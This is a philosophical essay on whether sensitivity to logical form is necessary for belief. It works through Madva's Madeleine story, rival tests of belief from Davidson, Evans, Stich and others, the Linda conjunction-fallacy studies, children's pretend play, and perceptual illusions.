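# Is sensitivity to logical form necessary for belief? The argument, and what it implies for animals, infants and artificial systems

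## Belief, logical form and the tests proposed for belief

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word "belief" for the state of taking something to be so. The word implies neither doubt nor solemn conviction. Most of the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) are mundane, such as that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person thinks about very few of her beliefs at any moment, but she still holds the rest, which come to mind when something prompts them. Beliefs also guide action. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) gives the stock example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside.

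Philosophers disagree about which creatures have beliefs, and about which of a creature's mental states are beliefs. Alex Madva (2015) argues for one test in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, on which a state is a belief only if it responds to the logical form of other states, for instance to the difference between "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason". If he is right, how a creature handles "not" and "or" bears on whether it has any beliefs. This applies to adults, infants and dogs, and also to large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots), which Mandelbaum and Ballarini now count among the candidates for having beliefs.

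Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a relation between a thinker and a proposition, where a proposition is whatever a sentence expresses. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. One person hopes that there is intelligent life near Alpha Centauri, another doubts it, and a third believes it. Desire differs from belief in its "direction of fit". Someone who believes a falsehood has made a mistake, but it is not a mistake to want something that has not happened. Perceiving usually produces belief, but a straight stick can look bent in water to a person who knows better. In imagining, a person represents something without taking it to be so. An association, such as the link that brings "pepper" to mind after "salt", is neither true nor false.

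### Logical form

The logical form of a thought or sentence is the structure that fixes what follows from it. Much of that structure comes from four small words. "P and Q" is true only if both parts are true. "P or Q" needs just one true part. "Not P" is true when P is false, and "if P then Q" rules out P's being true while Q is false. These words do the same work whatever the sentences around them are about, so some inferences are safe on any subject:

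- From "P and Q", infer P.
- From "if P then Q" and P, infer Q.
- From "P or Q" and "not P", infer Q. Logicians call this the disjunctive syllogism. The keys are in the coat or in the bag; they are not in the coat; so they are in the bag.

Logical form also includes which word names the subject and which describes it. Madva's example is the pair "John is a mason" and "Mason is a john", where "john" is slang for a prostitute's customer. The sentences use the same words, but the name in each becomes the description in the other, so different conclusions follow. Given that John is a neighbour, "John is a mason" implies that some neighbour is a mason, but "Mason is a john" does not.

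A logic textbook might give both sentences the same form, "a is F". Madva uses the term less abstractly. He ties logical form closely to truth conditions, or how the world must be for the thought to be true, so it matters which item stands in which place. He takes no side on what logical form ultimately is. Some philosophers regard it as a real structure beneath the surface of a sentence. Others start from the relation of sameness of form, so that "Snow is white" and its German translation can share a form without there being a third, abstract thing that both have.

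### Too loose and too strict

The obvious definition of belief, a state of taking the world to be a certain way, is too broad. Madva complains that it fails to separate beliefs from other states that are about something, "from primitive perceptions to complex imaginings". Even very simple organisms can represent the world. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and steer them down towards the oxygen-poor water that suits them. The philosopher Fred Dretske was willing to say that such a system represents the direction of safe water, but not that the bacterium believes anything, because it has no integrated set of such systems and learns nothing by association. He thought that how much more a creature needs in order to have beliefs was largely a question of how broadly to apply the word. Madva disagrees, and says he cares less about the label than about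 finding a real division between kinds of mental state.

Philosophers who wanted a tighter definition have asked for a good deal more, and each had a reason.

Donald Davidson (1982), in *Rational Animals*, proposed that a rational creature is one that has propositional attitudes, however confused or mistaken, and he held that only creatures with language have them. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out the consequence for animals as a syllogism: whatever has propositional attitudes has language, animals lack language, so animals lack propositional attitudes. The syllogism is valid, and Roskies grants that animals lack language. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that propositional attitudes require language, which Davidson supported in several ways.

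In one of his arguments, Davidson denied that a dog barking up a tree after a squirrel believes the squirrel is in the tree, though people would naturally say it does. He thought that a belief gets its particular content from a rich network of other beliefs, which a dog does not have. The dog may not know, for example, that trees have roots or need water. His critics reply that dogs know a fair amount about trees, including things people overlook, such as how trees smell and how they serve to mark territory. People can also hold a belief with very few related beliefs. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about it.

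Davidson's better-known argument is that believing requires a grasp of the possibility of being wrong, and hence the concept of a belief that could be false. Notes from the Wired, a reader's summary, gives his example of someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find none. He would not be surprised if he had had no view on the matter. Davidson took surprise to involve an awareness of the contrast between what one believed and what is the case. He then argued that a creature can get the idea of a mistake only through communication. Murphy's course notes, *Donald Davidson*, explain this step with two monkeys. One monkey, in poor light, reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees both the lion and the wrong reaction, and so has an example of error. A monkey living alone might suffer for the same error, but on Davidson's view it could never recognise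 the error as one.

The argument excludes small children as well as dogs. Many developmental psychologists have concluded that children do not understand that beliefs can be false until they are at least three, although others put the age lower. If the later age is right, Davidson has to say that two-year-olds believe nothing. He could require only a grasp that the world is independent of oneself, but Roskies argues that the evidence from infants and animals then counts against the link with language. In her view, the premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, which makes the argument invalid. The coin example does not settle much either, because a clash between an expectation and a perception might be enough for surprise, without any thought about the expectation.

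Both arguments rest on Davidson's general view that to have beliefs is to be interpretable by an observer who assumes that one is rational. Roskies finds no reason in this view to give speech a special status. Davidson would not have denied beliefs to a person who kept silent, and animals also do many things that make sense in light of beliefs and desires.

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, set a condition on all thought, including belief, which he called the generality constraint. In *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982 after his death, he argued that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G, provided that the combination makes sense. He reasoned that the thought that a is F draws on two abilities, one for thinking of a and one for thinking of something as F. If an ability worked in only one combination, we would have no reason to call it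 a separate ability. By this standard, a bird that registers hawks as overhead and worms as underground, but cannot represent a hawk as underground, does not think of hawks at all.

Evans's constraint concerns the range of thoughts a thinker can have, whereas Stephen Stich looked at the inferences between them. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) wanted to distinguish beliefs from the "subdoxastic" states that help to produce them, such as the states in which the visual system registers small differences between the images in the two eyes. He identified two marks of belief in the ordinary concept. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

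His best example is grammar. Suppose that every competent speaker's mind stores some rule of grammar, r, and that a linguist comes to believe that if r is a rule of the language, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if she also believes that r is a rule, but not if her language system merely stores r, even though it uses r in every sentence she utters. The stored rule is available only to a few specialised processes.

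This might exclude animals, whose knowledge often seems tied to a particular setting. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley says that animals can have "islands of practical rationality", meaning that they have reasons for acting in one context that they cannot carry over to another. Her account is about reasons for action, so it does not directly show that beliefs could be limited in the same way. But it does suggest that such limits alone are a poor reason to treat an animal as a mere mechanism.

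The remaining test is evidence-sensitivity, the disposition to revise a state when the evidence changes. Tamar Gendler used it to distinguish belief from what she calls "alief", an automatic response that ignores what the person knows. A visitor on a glass walkway above a canyon may tremble despite believing, on good evidence, that it will hold. The test seems to describe typical belief correctly, but dogmatists and people with delusions are a problem for treating it as a requirement, because they keep their convictions whatever they learn. Some philosophers answer that such people retain the capacity to respond to evidence but that something else, such as the need to protect their self-image, masks it. This reply saves the requirement by weakening it, and makes it much harder to test. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues, against both Gendler and Stich, that the states people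 express in words and the states that show only in their behaviour both meet these standards imperfectly, so the standards do not single out the states expressed in words as the real beliefs.

### Having a form and responding to one

Madva's condition is weaker than any of these. Roughly, a state must respond differently to thoughts that differ in logical form and similarly to thoughts that share one. The responses need not be wise, and the condition does not mention language, consciousness or the concept of belief. Madva argues that inferential promiscuity and evidence-sensitivity both presuppose it. This is plain enough for inferential promiscuity, Stich's test, since nobody draws a conclusion about Chomsky from "if r, then Chomsky is mistaken" without registering the "if".

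The condition concerns what a state does, whereas having a logical form is a matter of how the state is built. A sentence in a closed book has a logical form but responds to nothing. For a possible example of the reverse, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary organism that enters one state, alpha, when P is true and another, beta, when "P and Q" is true, although alpha and beta have no parts in common. Suppose that beta also triggers alpha. The organism then moves from "P and Q" to P, as logic permits, although nothing inside it stands for "and". It is less clear whether the organism is sensitive to form. If each such link needs separate wiring, the organism has only a list of reactions and will fail at the first new conjunction. If it can handle new conjunctions, it seems sensitive to form however it is built, though we would then suspect that it has some internal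 structure after all.

Madva keeps the two questions apart because philosophers disagree about what beliefs are. Representationalists hold that a belief is something stored in the mind. In Jerry Fodor's version, it is a sentence in an inner code, the "language of thought", that plays the right role in reasoning and action. Fodor's evidence was that anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, which is to be expected if thoughts have parts that can be rearranged. Other representationalists think that what is stored is more like a map, whose parts can also be rearranged. Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a pattern in what a person is inclined to do, say, feel and conclude, and that the inner workings don't matter. On their view, a visitor from space who fitted in perfectly as a tax lawyer would have beliefs about tax, whatever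 was in his head.

All of these views can accept the condition, since it concerns only how a state responds. Dispositionalists already include the readiness to accept whatever one sees to follow from a belief among the inclinations that make up that belief. Proponents of the maps view have the most to explain, because a map shows a lake in a definite place, and it is not obvious how one would draw the information that the lake is either east or west of the mountain.

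Madva offers form-sensitivity as a necessary condition for belief, not a sufficient one, so a state that passes a test for it may still not be a belief. Stich, for example, allowed that subdoxastic states may enter into genuine inferences within their own specialised systems. If they do, some of them could be sensitive to logical form without being beliefs.

If dogs turned out to ignore logical form altogether, one could infer either that they have no beliefs or that sensitivity to logical form is not necessary for belief. Roskies observes that she and Davidson likewise argue in opposite directions from the same link between rationality and propositional attitudes. Davidson denies that animals have the attitudes and concludes that they are not rational, whereas Roskies sees them behave rationally and concludes that they have the attitudes. Madva cannot simply conclude that dogs have no beliefs,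 because he rejects the stricter tests partly on the ground that they deny beliefs to infants and animals.

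## Madeleine's four trains of thought: the argument for the condition

Madva argues for the condition with a story. Madeleine is daydreaming while her friend Theo tells her some gossip, and she catches only two words, "Mason" and "John". She doesn't want to admit that she wasn't listening, so she tries to work out whether he said that John is a mason or that Mason is a john. She heard the same two words either way, so what she comes to believe must depend on more than the words. Madva continues the story in four ways.

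In the simplest train of thought, Madeleine decides that Theo was breaking bad news about Mason. She already believes that Mason is one of her closest friends, and she concludes with dismay that one of her closest friends is a john. Her belief about the friendship responds to what the new thought claims about Mason, not just to its mention of him. Madva holds that a state must at least be able to respond in this way, in cases this easy, to be a belief.

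In another version, Madeleine cannot bear the conclusion. She thinks that none of her friends would do such a thing, decides that Mason doesn't either, and accuses Theo of spreading rumours. This may well be irrational, since she may know that Theo is reliable. But to be irrational in this way, she has to notice that three claims are inconsistent: Mason is her friend, Mason is a john, and none of her friends is a john. If she had missed the "none", she would have had no reason to reject any of them. Her obstinacy is therefore compatible with her having beliefs, and even requires those beliefs to be sensitive to logical form.

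Madeleine can also get muddled. She thinks that Mason is a john, that John is a friend of hers, and so that one of her friends is a mason. She asks Theo whether John is a Freemason or works in stone. "John is not a mason!" says Theo, and she sees her mistake and reasons correctly from then on. Madva calls this a performance error, a momentary failure to use an ability that one has. He suggests that an association may have caused it. Madeleine was trying to remember the lyrics of "Unforgettable", and she had recently learned that Nat King Cole was rumoured to have been a Freemason, so the word "Mason" made her wonder about her acquaintances. She can still follow the inference once she pays attention.

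The last version begins with the same muddle, but correction doesn't help. When Theo denies that John is a mason, Madeleine thinks that he isn't one, recalls that he is her friend, and concludes that one of her friends is a mason. She asks again what sort of mason he is. Theo insists that John is not a mason of any kind, and she asks how he took up masonry. The more often Theo denies it, the more strongly she is disposed to treat John as a mason. Only the pairing of "John" with "mason" seems to affect her. Madva concludes that at least one of the states involved is not sensitive to logical form.

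The muddled Madeleine and the uncorrectable one start with the same foolish question, so the error alone does not distinguish them. Madva supposes instead that Theo really did say "John is a mason". Both women ask what sort of mason he is, which is now a sensible question. But the muddled Madeleine would have dropped it if Theo had denied that John was a mason. The uncorrectable one would have asked it whatever Theo said about the two men, so she is right only by luck. A single correct response is therefore weak evidence of form-sensitivity. To test for it, one has to change the logical form and see whether the response changes too.

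### The two conditions

Madva states two requirements, which he labels "different-different" and "same-similar":

- A mental state is sensitive to logical form only if it responds in different ways to states that differ in logical form.
- A mental state is sensitive to logical form only if it responds in similar ways to states that share a logical form.

The uncorrectable Madeleine violates the different-different condition. To illustrate the same-similar condition, Madva imagines her talking to a sarcastic granddaughter. Madeleine exclaims "A comedian, my granddaughter!" but could just as well have said "My granddaughter is a comedian!" Someone who understood both remarks, yet reacted as if they meant quite different things, would not be responding to their logical form.

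The conditions apply only when other things are equal. The thoughts must not be especially complex, the concepts must be familiar, and the thinker must not be impaired by fatigue, drugs or brain damage. Madva adds that the thinker may need to know both wordings equally well, though he is unsure how much this matters, since people have little trouble understanding Yoda's unusual word order.

Each condition makes up for a weakness in the other. A device that only detected the word "not" could distinguish "John is a mason" from "John is not a mason", but it would also wrongly distinguish "John is not a mason" from "John is no mason". Similarly, one that tracked only word order could distinguish "John is a mason" from "Mason is a john", but it would treat the two remarks about the granddaughter as different thoughts.

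Taken literally, the different-different condition is too strong. A person who believes that rain will stop the match correctly draws the same conclusion from "it is raining" as from "it is raining and windy". Madva has starker contrasts in mind, and he does not say how a state must respond on any one occasion. The condition can reasonably be read as requiring that the difference in form affect something the person would infer or do. For instance, the wind would matter if she were also planning to fly a kite.

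The response must also be to the form itself, not to a side effect of it. Suppose a doctor persuades a patient to stand up, and the patient's blood pressure falls. The fall is a response to standing up, so it doesn't show that blood pressure is sensitive to argument.

### From the story to a conclusion about belief

Madva relies on his examples and does not set out a formal argument, but the reasoning seems to run as follows:

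1. In simple cases, and other things being equal, a belief interacts with other thoughts according to their content.
2. The content of a thought depends on its logical form, and not only on what the thought is about.
3. So, in simple cases and other things being equal, a belief responds differently to thoughts that differ in logical form and similarly to thoughts that share one.
4. The uncorrectable Madeleine has a state that does not respond in this way, although the case is simple and other things are equal.
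5. So that state is not a belief.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, because "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason" are about the same man and the same trade. Step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, given the generous reading of "different ways" above. Premises 1 and 4 are more open to challenge.

Madva conjectures that inferential promiscuity and evidence-sensitivity both presuppose form-sensitivity, which gives premise 1 some support. The link with evidence is less obvious, but evidence often comes as a claim, and "the train has left" and "the train has not left" support opposite conclusions. A state that ignored "not" could not respond correctly to such evidence.

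A form-insensitive state could still respond to evidence of another kind. On the usual account of associations, described in *A Patchier Picture Still* (Stammers 2017), a link between two things can fade if one keeps appearing without the other, but a single statement cannot change it. Madva allows for this by saying that a form-insensitive state would be open only to a very narrow range of "evidence". With that restriction his conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't give someone who doubts that beliefs must take part in inference or respond to claims a reason to accept premise 1.

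Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, offers a reason that such a person might accept, which is that we use beliefs to predict what people will do. Suppose we say that a woman believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that she will drown if the dam breaks. She wants to live. If she would never conclude that the dam will break, those beliefs give us no reason to expect her to flee. Cherniak argues that a theory with no rationality requirement makes beliefs useless for prediction, while one that demands perfect rationality excludes every creature with limited time and memory. He therefore requires a believer to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would be useful by her own lights.

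Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, reject even this. They write, "Believers can be as bizarrely irrational as you like". They argue that ordinary human irrationality is continuous with more extreme irrationality, and that we can conceive of whole communities whose beliefs are not even minimally rational. They also think that we understand belief partly from the inside, as a feeling of conviction. On this view, if the uncorrectable Madeleine feels convinced that John is a mason, she presumably believes it. Cherniak had already objected to a similar theory of Bertrand Russell's, on which believing something means having it in mind with a feeling of assent. He argued that such a theory leaves our everyday success in predicting one another unexplained.

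The two sides are partly answering different questions. Smithies and colleagues ask whether our concept of belief rules out mad believers, whereas Madva asks which states in real minds belong to the same kind. Being able to conceive of a mad community does not show that its states are of the same kind as ours. But if Madva is making a claim about psychological kinds, a story about Madeleine cannot establish it alone. The claim also needs evidence that the states we ordinarily call beliefs respond to logical form, and that states insensitive to it work differently.

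### What is wrong with Madeleine?

Madva admits that the uncorrectable Madeleine is so strange that one might blame a general breakdown in her rather than her mental states. He replies that the story is only an analogy, and that the experiments on implicit attitudes that interest him study healthy adults, whose responses such a breakdown would not explain. The reply is fair for the experiments, but it does not settle how to describe Madeleine.

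Perhaps Madeleine misses the word "not". She would then misunderstand Theo as saying that John is a mason, form an ordinary belief that he is, and ask a natural question. Madva excludes this possibility by stipulating that she does think "John is not a mason". An experimenter cannot stipulate what an infant or animal has understood, so a failed test could reflect either misunderstanding or insensitivity to logical form.

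Another possibility is that she does believe that John is a mason but came to believe it in an absurd way. Sensitivity in formation means that the logical form of what a thinker takes in determines which state she ends up in, and sensitivity in use means that the state then combines with her other states by logical form. Madeleine's disposition to treat John as a mason plainly fails in formation, because denials strengthen it. It looks better in use, since anyone who believed that John was a mason might ask what sort. But her thought that John is *not* a mason fails in use, because she draws the opposite conclusion from it. The story leaves open whether a state that failed only in formation could still be a belief.

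Madeleine's questions make no sense as reasoning, but they are easy to predict if she has an association that grows stronger whenever "John" and "mason" occur together. This explanation is a better reason to deny that the state is a belief than our failure to understand her, because it identifies a different kind of process that would produce the same behaviour. The denial is still an inference to the best explanation, and evidence that the state responds to logical form in other settings could overturn it.

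Other philosophers draw the boundary in similar but not identical places. Helton defends a "revisability" view, on which a state can be a belief even if it often survives contrary evidence, provided it can change in response. The conviction of the Madeleine who refuses to think badly of Mason can therefore be a belief, as long as evidence could in principle move her. If nothing could, Helton would deny that it was a belief, whereas Madva could still count it as one. Ganapini (2020), in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, holds that people respond to perceived irrationality in their beliefs by restoring coherence, or at least by clearly trying to. The muddled Madeleine does this when Theo corrects her. The uncorrectable Madeleine is harder to classify by Ganapini's test, since she never seems to perceive that anything is wrong.

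### Creatures with nothing to respond to

A creature with no thoughts containing "not" or "if" can never mistakenly treat "P" and "not P" alike, because it never thinks "not P". If the different-different condition only forbids that mistake, such a creature satisfies it trivially, and so does a magnetic bacterium. The condition would then fail to rule out the primitive states that Madva wants to exclude.

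He does say that a form-sensitive state must be one that *would* respond appropriately in other circumstances, which helps a little. A smoke alarm that has never gone off is still sensitive to smoke, unlike a brick. But if a creature cannot have a negated thought, there may be no fact about how its states would respond to one. The condition therefore seems to need to require also that the creature can have at least some thoughts that differ in logical form, and that the state in question responds to the difference.

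The difference need not involve negation. For Madva, it also matters which item stands in which place, so an animal might qualify by distinguishing a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog. But the addition has a drawback for him. He favours form-sensitivity partly because it leaves room for animals and infants to have beliefs, and once trivial satisfaction no longer counts, evidence has to show that each of them meets the condition.

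Madva does not say how many logical words a state must respond to. He lists contrasts that researchers had not yet tested on implicit attitudes, including "and" with "or", "some" with "all", past with present, and what someone must do with what they may do. He expects implicit attitudes to be insensitive to all such differences. If they responded to only some, he says, they would lie "between" belief and non-belief. This fits poorly with a strict necessary condition, which partial sensitivity either meets or doesn't. The most charitable reading is that a state with no sensitivity to logical form is not a belief, and that states with some sensitivity can be more or less like beliefs.

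There is also no figure for how reliable the response must be. Cherniak requires only "some" suitable inferences and actions, but a believer must also not do too many unsuitable things. Otherwise a creature that behaved at random would eventually qualify as having any beliefs we chose to attribute to it. Stammers argues that states form a continuum, and that some ordinary beliefs respond less to evidence and influence other attitudes less than some implicit attitudes do. If she is right, any high threshold will exclude states that most people would call beliefs. Her argument is less of a problem for the weaker claim that beliefs need some sensitivity to form, because a belief that resists evidence can still be sensitive to "not".

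### Adults who get "and" wrong

Ordinary adults make elementary logical mistakes, so one might worry that the condition denies them beliefs. In the best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman, Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

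The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 85% of the students chose it. This is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this mistake because they judge by how well a description fits Linda, and "feminist" fits her much better than "bank teller" does.

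The error persisted. When another group was given a correct argument and a bad one based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, 65% found the bad one more convincing. With a hypothetical $10 bet, the error rate fell only to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still made the mistake on a rating scale.

Yet the students rated the two statements differently, though in the wrong order, so they did not break the different-different condition. People can evidently understand a conjunction, and infer its parts from it, while misjudging its probability. In a version about tennis, 72% of respondents thought Björn Borg more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Tversky and Kahneman gave a separate group of 56 students various sequences of sets and asked which descriptions each one fitted. Almost everyone in this group counted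 a sequence as fitting "lose the first set but win the match" only if both parts were true.

Correction also worked, at least sometimes. When the researchers showed 24 physicians that they had made the same error about patients' symptoms, most seemed surprised and dismayed. On a question about heart attacks, 65% of students erred when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated beforehand how many of the men were over 55.

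The fallacy is a problem for a simple contrast between passing slips and systematic failures, because it is systematic and yet people can often correct it. Smithies and colleagues report that psychologists of reasoning now generally accept that some errors reflect flaws in our underlying competence, and not just lapses in using it. They also describe Peter Wason's selection task, in which people see four cards showing A, B, 1 and 2 and have to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 1 on the other. Most see that they must turn over the A, but few see that they must turn over the 2, which would break the rule if there were an A on its back. People find some inferences with "if" easy and others hard. None of this resembles the version of Madeleine whom no correction could ever reach, and even Smithies and colleagues think that such experiments do not refute a minimal rationality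 requirement.

One of Tversky and Kahneman's results bears more directly on the same-similar condition. On a nine-point scale, one group gave an average rating of 3.3 to the probability that Linda is a bank teller, while a different group gave 3.9 to the probability that she is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The two statements are true in exactly the same circumstances. If that were enough for them to share a logical form, ordinary beliefs would often fail the condition. Madva can save the condition by replying that he meant it for cases where one merely rearranges the words, and that the longer statement adds a clause, but this reply narrows the condition considerably.

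### Whole contents and words

Madva considers the objection that the same-similar condition requires people to respond to the whole content of a thought and to nothing else. People react to more than content. "To the victor go the spoils" has a rhythm that "The spoils go to the victor" lacks, and either might put someone in a bad mood by reminding him of political cronyism. Madva answers that such reactions do not usually interfere with understanding. If Madeleine uses either sentence to argue that the winner of the next poker hand should take the whole pot, Theo will make much the same inferences and objections whichever she chooses. The condition requires only that responses be similar enough in these respects.

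A more serious worry is that the condition is too linguistic, since "I kid you not" means nothing to a dog or a young baby. Madva replies that logical form need not involve words. Researchers mostly use sentences because they are easier to work with, and those who write about animal minds, such as José Luis Bermúdez in his work on "proto-inference", already look for wordless counterparts. Cherniak likewise allows that a child without language makes an inference when her beliefs and desires lead her, in the right way, to act appropriately. Madva's own example is an animal that learns that one sight signals the start of something painful and another its end. The animal would do well to prefer the second, although both occur together with pain.

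This shows that a test can do without words, but it is less clear that it tests for logical form. A creature might track whether a signal goes with a pain starting or stopping without having anything like "not" or "if". Madva's broad use of "logical form" may cover such cases, but the more it covers, the closer the condition comes to requiring only that a state respond to differences in content, which many perceptual states also do. A narrower condition that required "not", "or" and "if" would distinguish belief from those states more clearly, but it would be harder for animals and infants to meet.

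## A pretend tea party and a visual illusion: imagining and perceiving compared with believing

Madva wanted his condition to distinguish beliefs from imaginings and perceptions. It is more likely to succeed for perceptions than for imaginings, because adults can reason quite strictly about things they are only imagining, and even two-year-olds seem to do something similar in play.

Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, describes an experiment with ten children aged 26 to 36 months. The experimenter told each child that it was a toy seal's birthday and that his friends were coming to a party. The child "filled" two toy cups from a bottle, with juice or tea or whatever the child said was in it. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back beside the other, then asked the child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Both cups were empty throughout. All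 ten children chose correctly, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

In another episode of the party, the seal tipped a "full" cup over a toy pig's head. One child wiped the pig with a tissue and another refilled the cup. The experimenter also built a "bath" out of four bricks, scooped a cup through it and asked what was in the cup. Nine of the ten children gave a suitable answer, such as "water". A toy lamb had undressed for the bath, and all nine children who were asked to dress it again went to the bare patch of table where its imaginary clothes lay. In the few failures across the experiment, children stayed silent or said "don't know", and none gave a wrong answer.

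Leslie concludes that the children were drawing inferences from something they knew to be false. They supposed that the cups held juice and applied their knowledge that liquid pours out of an upturned real cup and leaves it empty. The cup test alone is weak evidence for this, because a child who merely linked tipping with the word "empty" would also have pointed to the right cup. The other episodes make such a link a less likely explanation, since each called for a different conclusion. But none of them varied the use of "not" or "or". Leslie also holds that a child can pretend without contradiction that an empty cup is full, but not that a cup is both full and empty. The tea party did not test this part of his theory.

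Adult pretence gives clearer examples. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich asked ten college students to act out scenes. One "cashier" charged $4.85 for a meal, took $20 in play money and correctly gave $15.15 in change. Another student, playing a diner, ordered ranch dressing on her salad. The "waitress" told her they didn't have ranch, only a vinaigrette, and she accepted that instead. She would presumably have kept to her order if the waitress had said they did have ranch. Nichols and Stich offer these scenes as illustrations, not statistical data, but it is hard to see how people could keep up such a conversation if their imaginings were insensitive to "not".

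### One code for pretence and belief

Nichols and Stich explain these abilities with a diagram of the mind in which each "box" stands for a kind of mental state. Beliefs go in one box and desires in another. A box is not a place in the brain, and two states share one only because they have similar causes and effects. Nichols and Stich add a "Possible World Box", a workspace for describing how things would be on some assumption. On their theory, the tea party goes roughly as follows:

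1. The child puts the premises of the game into the workspace: we are having a tea party, and these cups contain juice.
2. She adds everything she already believes, including what she knows about cups and liquids.
3. A mechanism called the UpDater removes or changes whatever conflicts with the premises, such as her belief that the cups are empty. The same mechanism revises her beliefs when she learns something new.
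4. She sees the experimenter tip the green cup. Her ordinary inference mechanism, the one that produces new beliefs from old ones, adds to the workspace that the green cup is empty.

Nichols and Stich suggest that all this is possible because the contents of the workspace are in the same "code" as beliefs. Two representations share a code if they have the same logical form and get their content in the same way. The code need not resemble a language, and Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows in detail how the updating works. But the updating has to be sensitive to logical form, since a mechanism that treated "the cup is full" and "the cup is not full" alike could not find the beliefs that conflict with the game.

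According to Stich and Tarzia (2015), Leslie regards pretence as an early form of the ability to attribute mental states, whereas Nichols and Stich think that young children understand it only as a way of behaving. On both theories, though, children draw inferences from what they pretend.

If either theory is right, Madva's condition does not distinguish imaginings from beliefs, because the complex imaginings that Madva wanted to exclude also meet it. Sensitivity to logical form could still be *necessary* for belief, but the stronger claim that it separates belief from imagination would be false.

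Something else must separate imagining from believing. Beliefs are supposed to be true, but we can imagine whatever we like. When a customer in one of the students' pretend restaurants asked for a sharper knife, the "waiter" brought him a two-handed Japanese sword and accidentally beheaded the customer's companion with it. He needed no evidence for any of this. Imaginings also affect action differently. A thirsty child who believed there was juice in the cup would try to drink it. A child who only pretends there is juice acts, according to Nichols and Stich, from a real desire to behave in a way that fits the story. Afterwards she does not believe she had any juice, just as none of the students thought they had really been in a restaurant.

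Madva cannot use response to evidence to distinguish belief from imagining, because he rejects it as too strict a test of belief. Guidance of action works better, since a dogmatist will act on his conviction even when he loses money and friends over it, and a daydreamer won't do that for a daydream. Madva could add a requirement that beliefs guide action without giving up anything he has said, but then that requirement would exclude imaginings, rather than sensitivity to logical form.

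He might instead deny that the tea party experiment gives an example of a form-sensitive state that is not a belief. Some philosophers think that pretending takes only beliefs and desires, including beliefs about what *would* happen to a cup if it were full and someone tipped it. On this view, the children were reasoning with ordinary beliefs. Their answers are compatible both with this view and with the view that imagining is a separate state.

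### Lines that go on looking unequal

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Crane, in *The nonconceptual content of experience*, uses the illusion to argue that perceptions are not beliefs. If they were, anyone who had measured the lines would believe both that they are equal and that they are not. David Armstrong, who thought that perceiving was a way of acquiring beliefs, had suggested that the person is only inclined to believe that the lines differ, and that her other beliefs suppress this inclination. Crane replies that an ordinary inclination to believe something goes away when we get conclusive evidence against it, but this one remains after the lines have been measured.

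This shows only that perceptions resist evidence, as dogmatic beliefs do. Crane's other argument, that we do not infer perceptions from other perceptions, is more relevant to logical form. Suppose someone sees one day that a coat is red, and on another day, in the dark, sees that it is torn. She can infer that the coat is red and torn, but the result is a belief rather than another perception. If she had seen the colour and the tear together, she would have had a single perception of a red, torn coat, with nothing to infer.

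Crane builds an account of concepts on this difference. Someone who believes that Ann is a doctor, that Bob is a doctor and that Ann is not Bob will tend to believe that there are at least two doctors. We can explain this only if the beliefs about Ann and Bob share a part. Crane calls such a part a concept, meaning a constituent of a mental state that matters to inference. He argues that perceptions do not need such constituents, because they do not enter into inferences with one another. A thing can represent something without having the concepts we would use to describe what it represents. In an extreme case, a tree's seventy rings indicate that it is seventy years old, although a tree has no concept of a year.

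Crane considers an objection to this. Nobody can see that a table is brown and rectangular without seeing that it is brown, which looks like the inference from "P and Q" to P. He answers that perceptions do have some structure, but a different kind from beliefs. A person can believe that there is a brown table next door without having any idea of its shape, but cannot normally see that a table is brown without seeing what shape it is. Perception presents colour and shape together, as a picture does. A picture of a brown, rectangular table already includes the brown, so nobody has to infer the part from the whole.

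The Müller-Lyer illusion also fairly directly tests Madva's different-different condition. Suppose we tell someone either that the lines are equal or that they are not. She understands both statements, which are simple enough for Madva's purposes. Her belief about the lines responds to the difference between the statements, but the lines look the same to her either way.

### A stone that moves and stays still

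Crane (1988) discusses a stranger case in *The Waterfall Illusion*. If a person stares at a waterfall for a while and then looks at a stone beside it, the stone seems to drift upwards but also to stay where it is. Crane thinks this conflict lies within a single experience, whereas in the Müller-Lyer illusion a perception conflicts with a belief.

His argument depends on a principle inspired by the logician Gottlob Frege. If a person can rationally judge that something is F and that the same thing is not G, then F and G are different concepts. For example, someone who does not know that table sugar is sucrose might judge that a jar contains sucrose but not sugar, so she has two concepts for one substance. In the illusion, the stone looks both moving and not moving. If the principle applied to this experience, "moving" would have to be a different concept from itself, which is absurd. Crane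 tentatively concludes that the principle holds for judgement and belief but not for perception, and that perceptions are therefore not composed of concepts.

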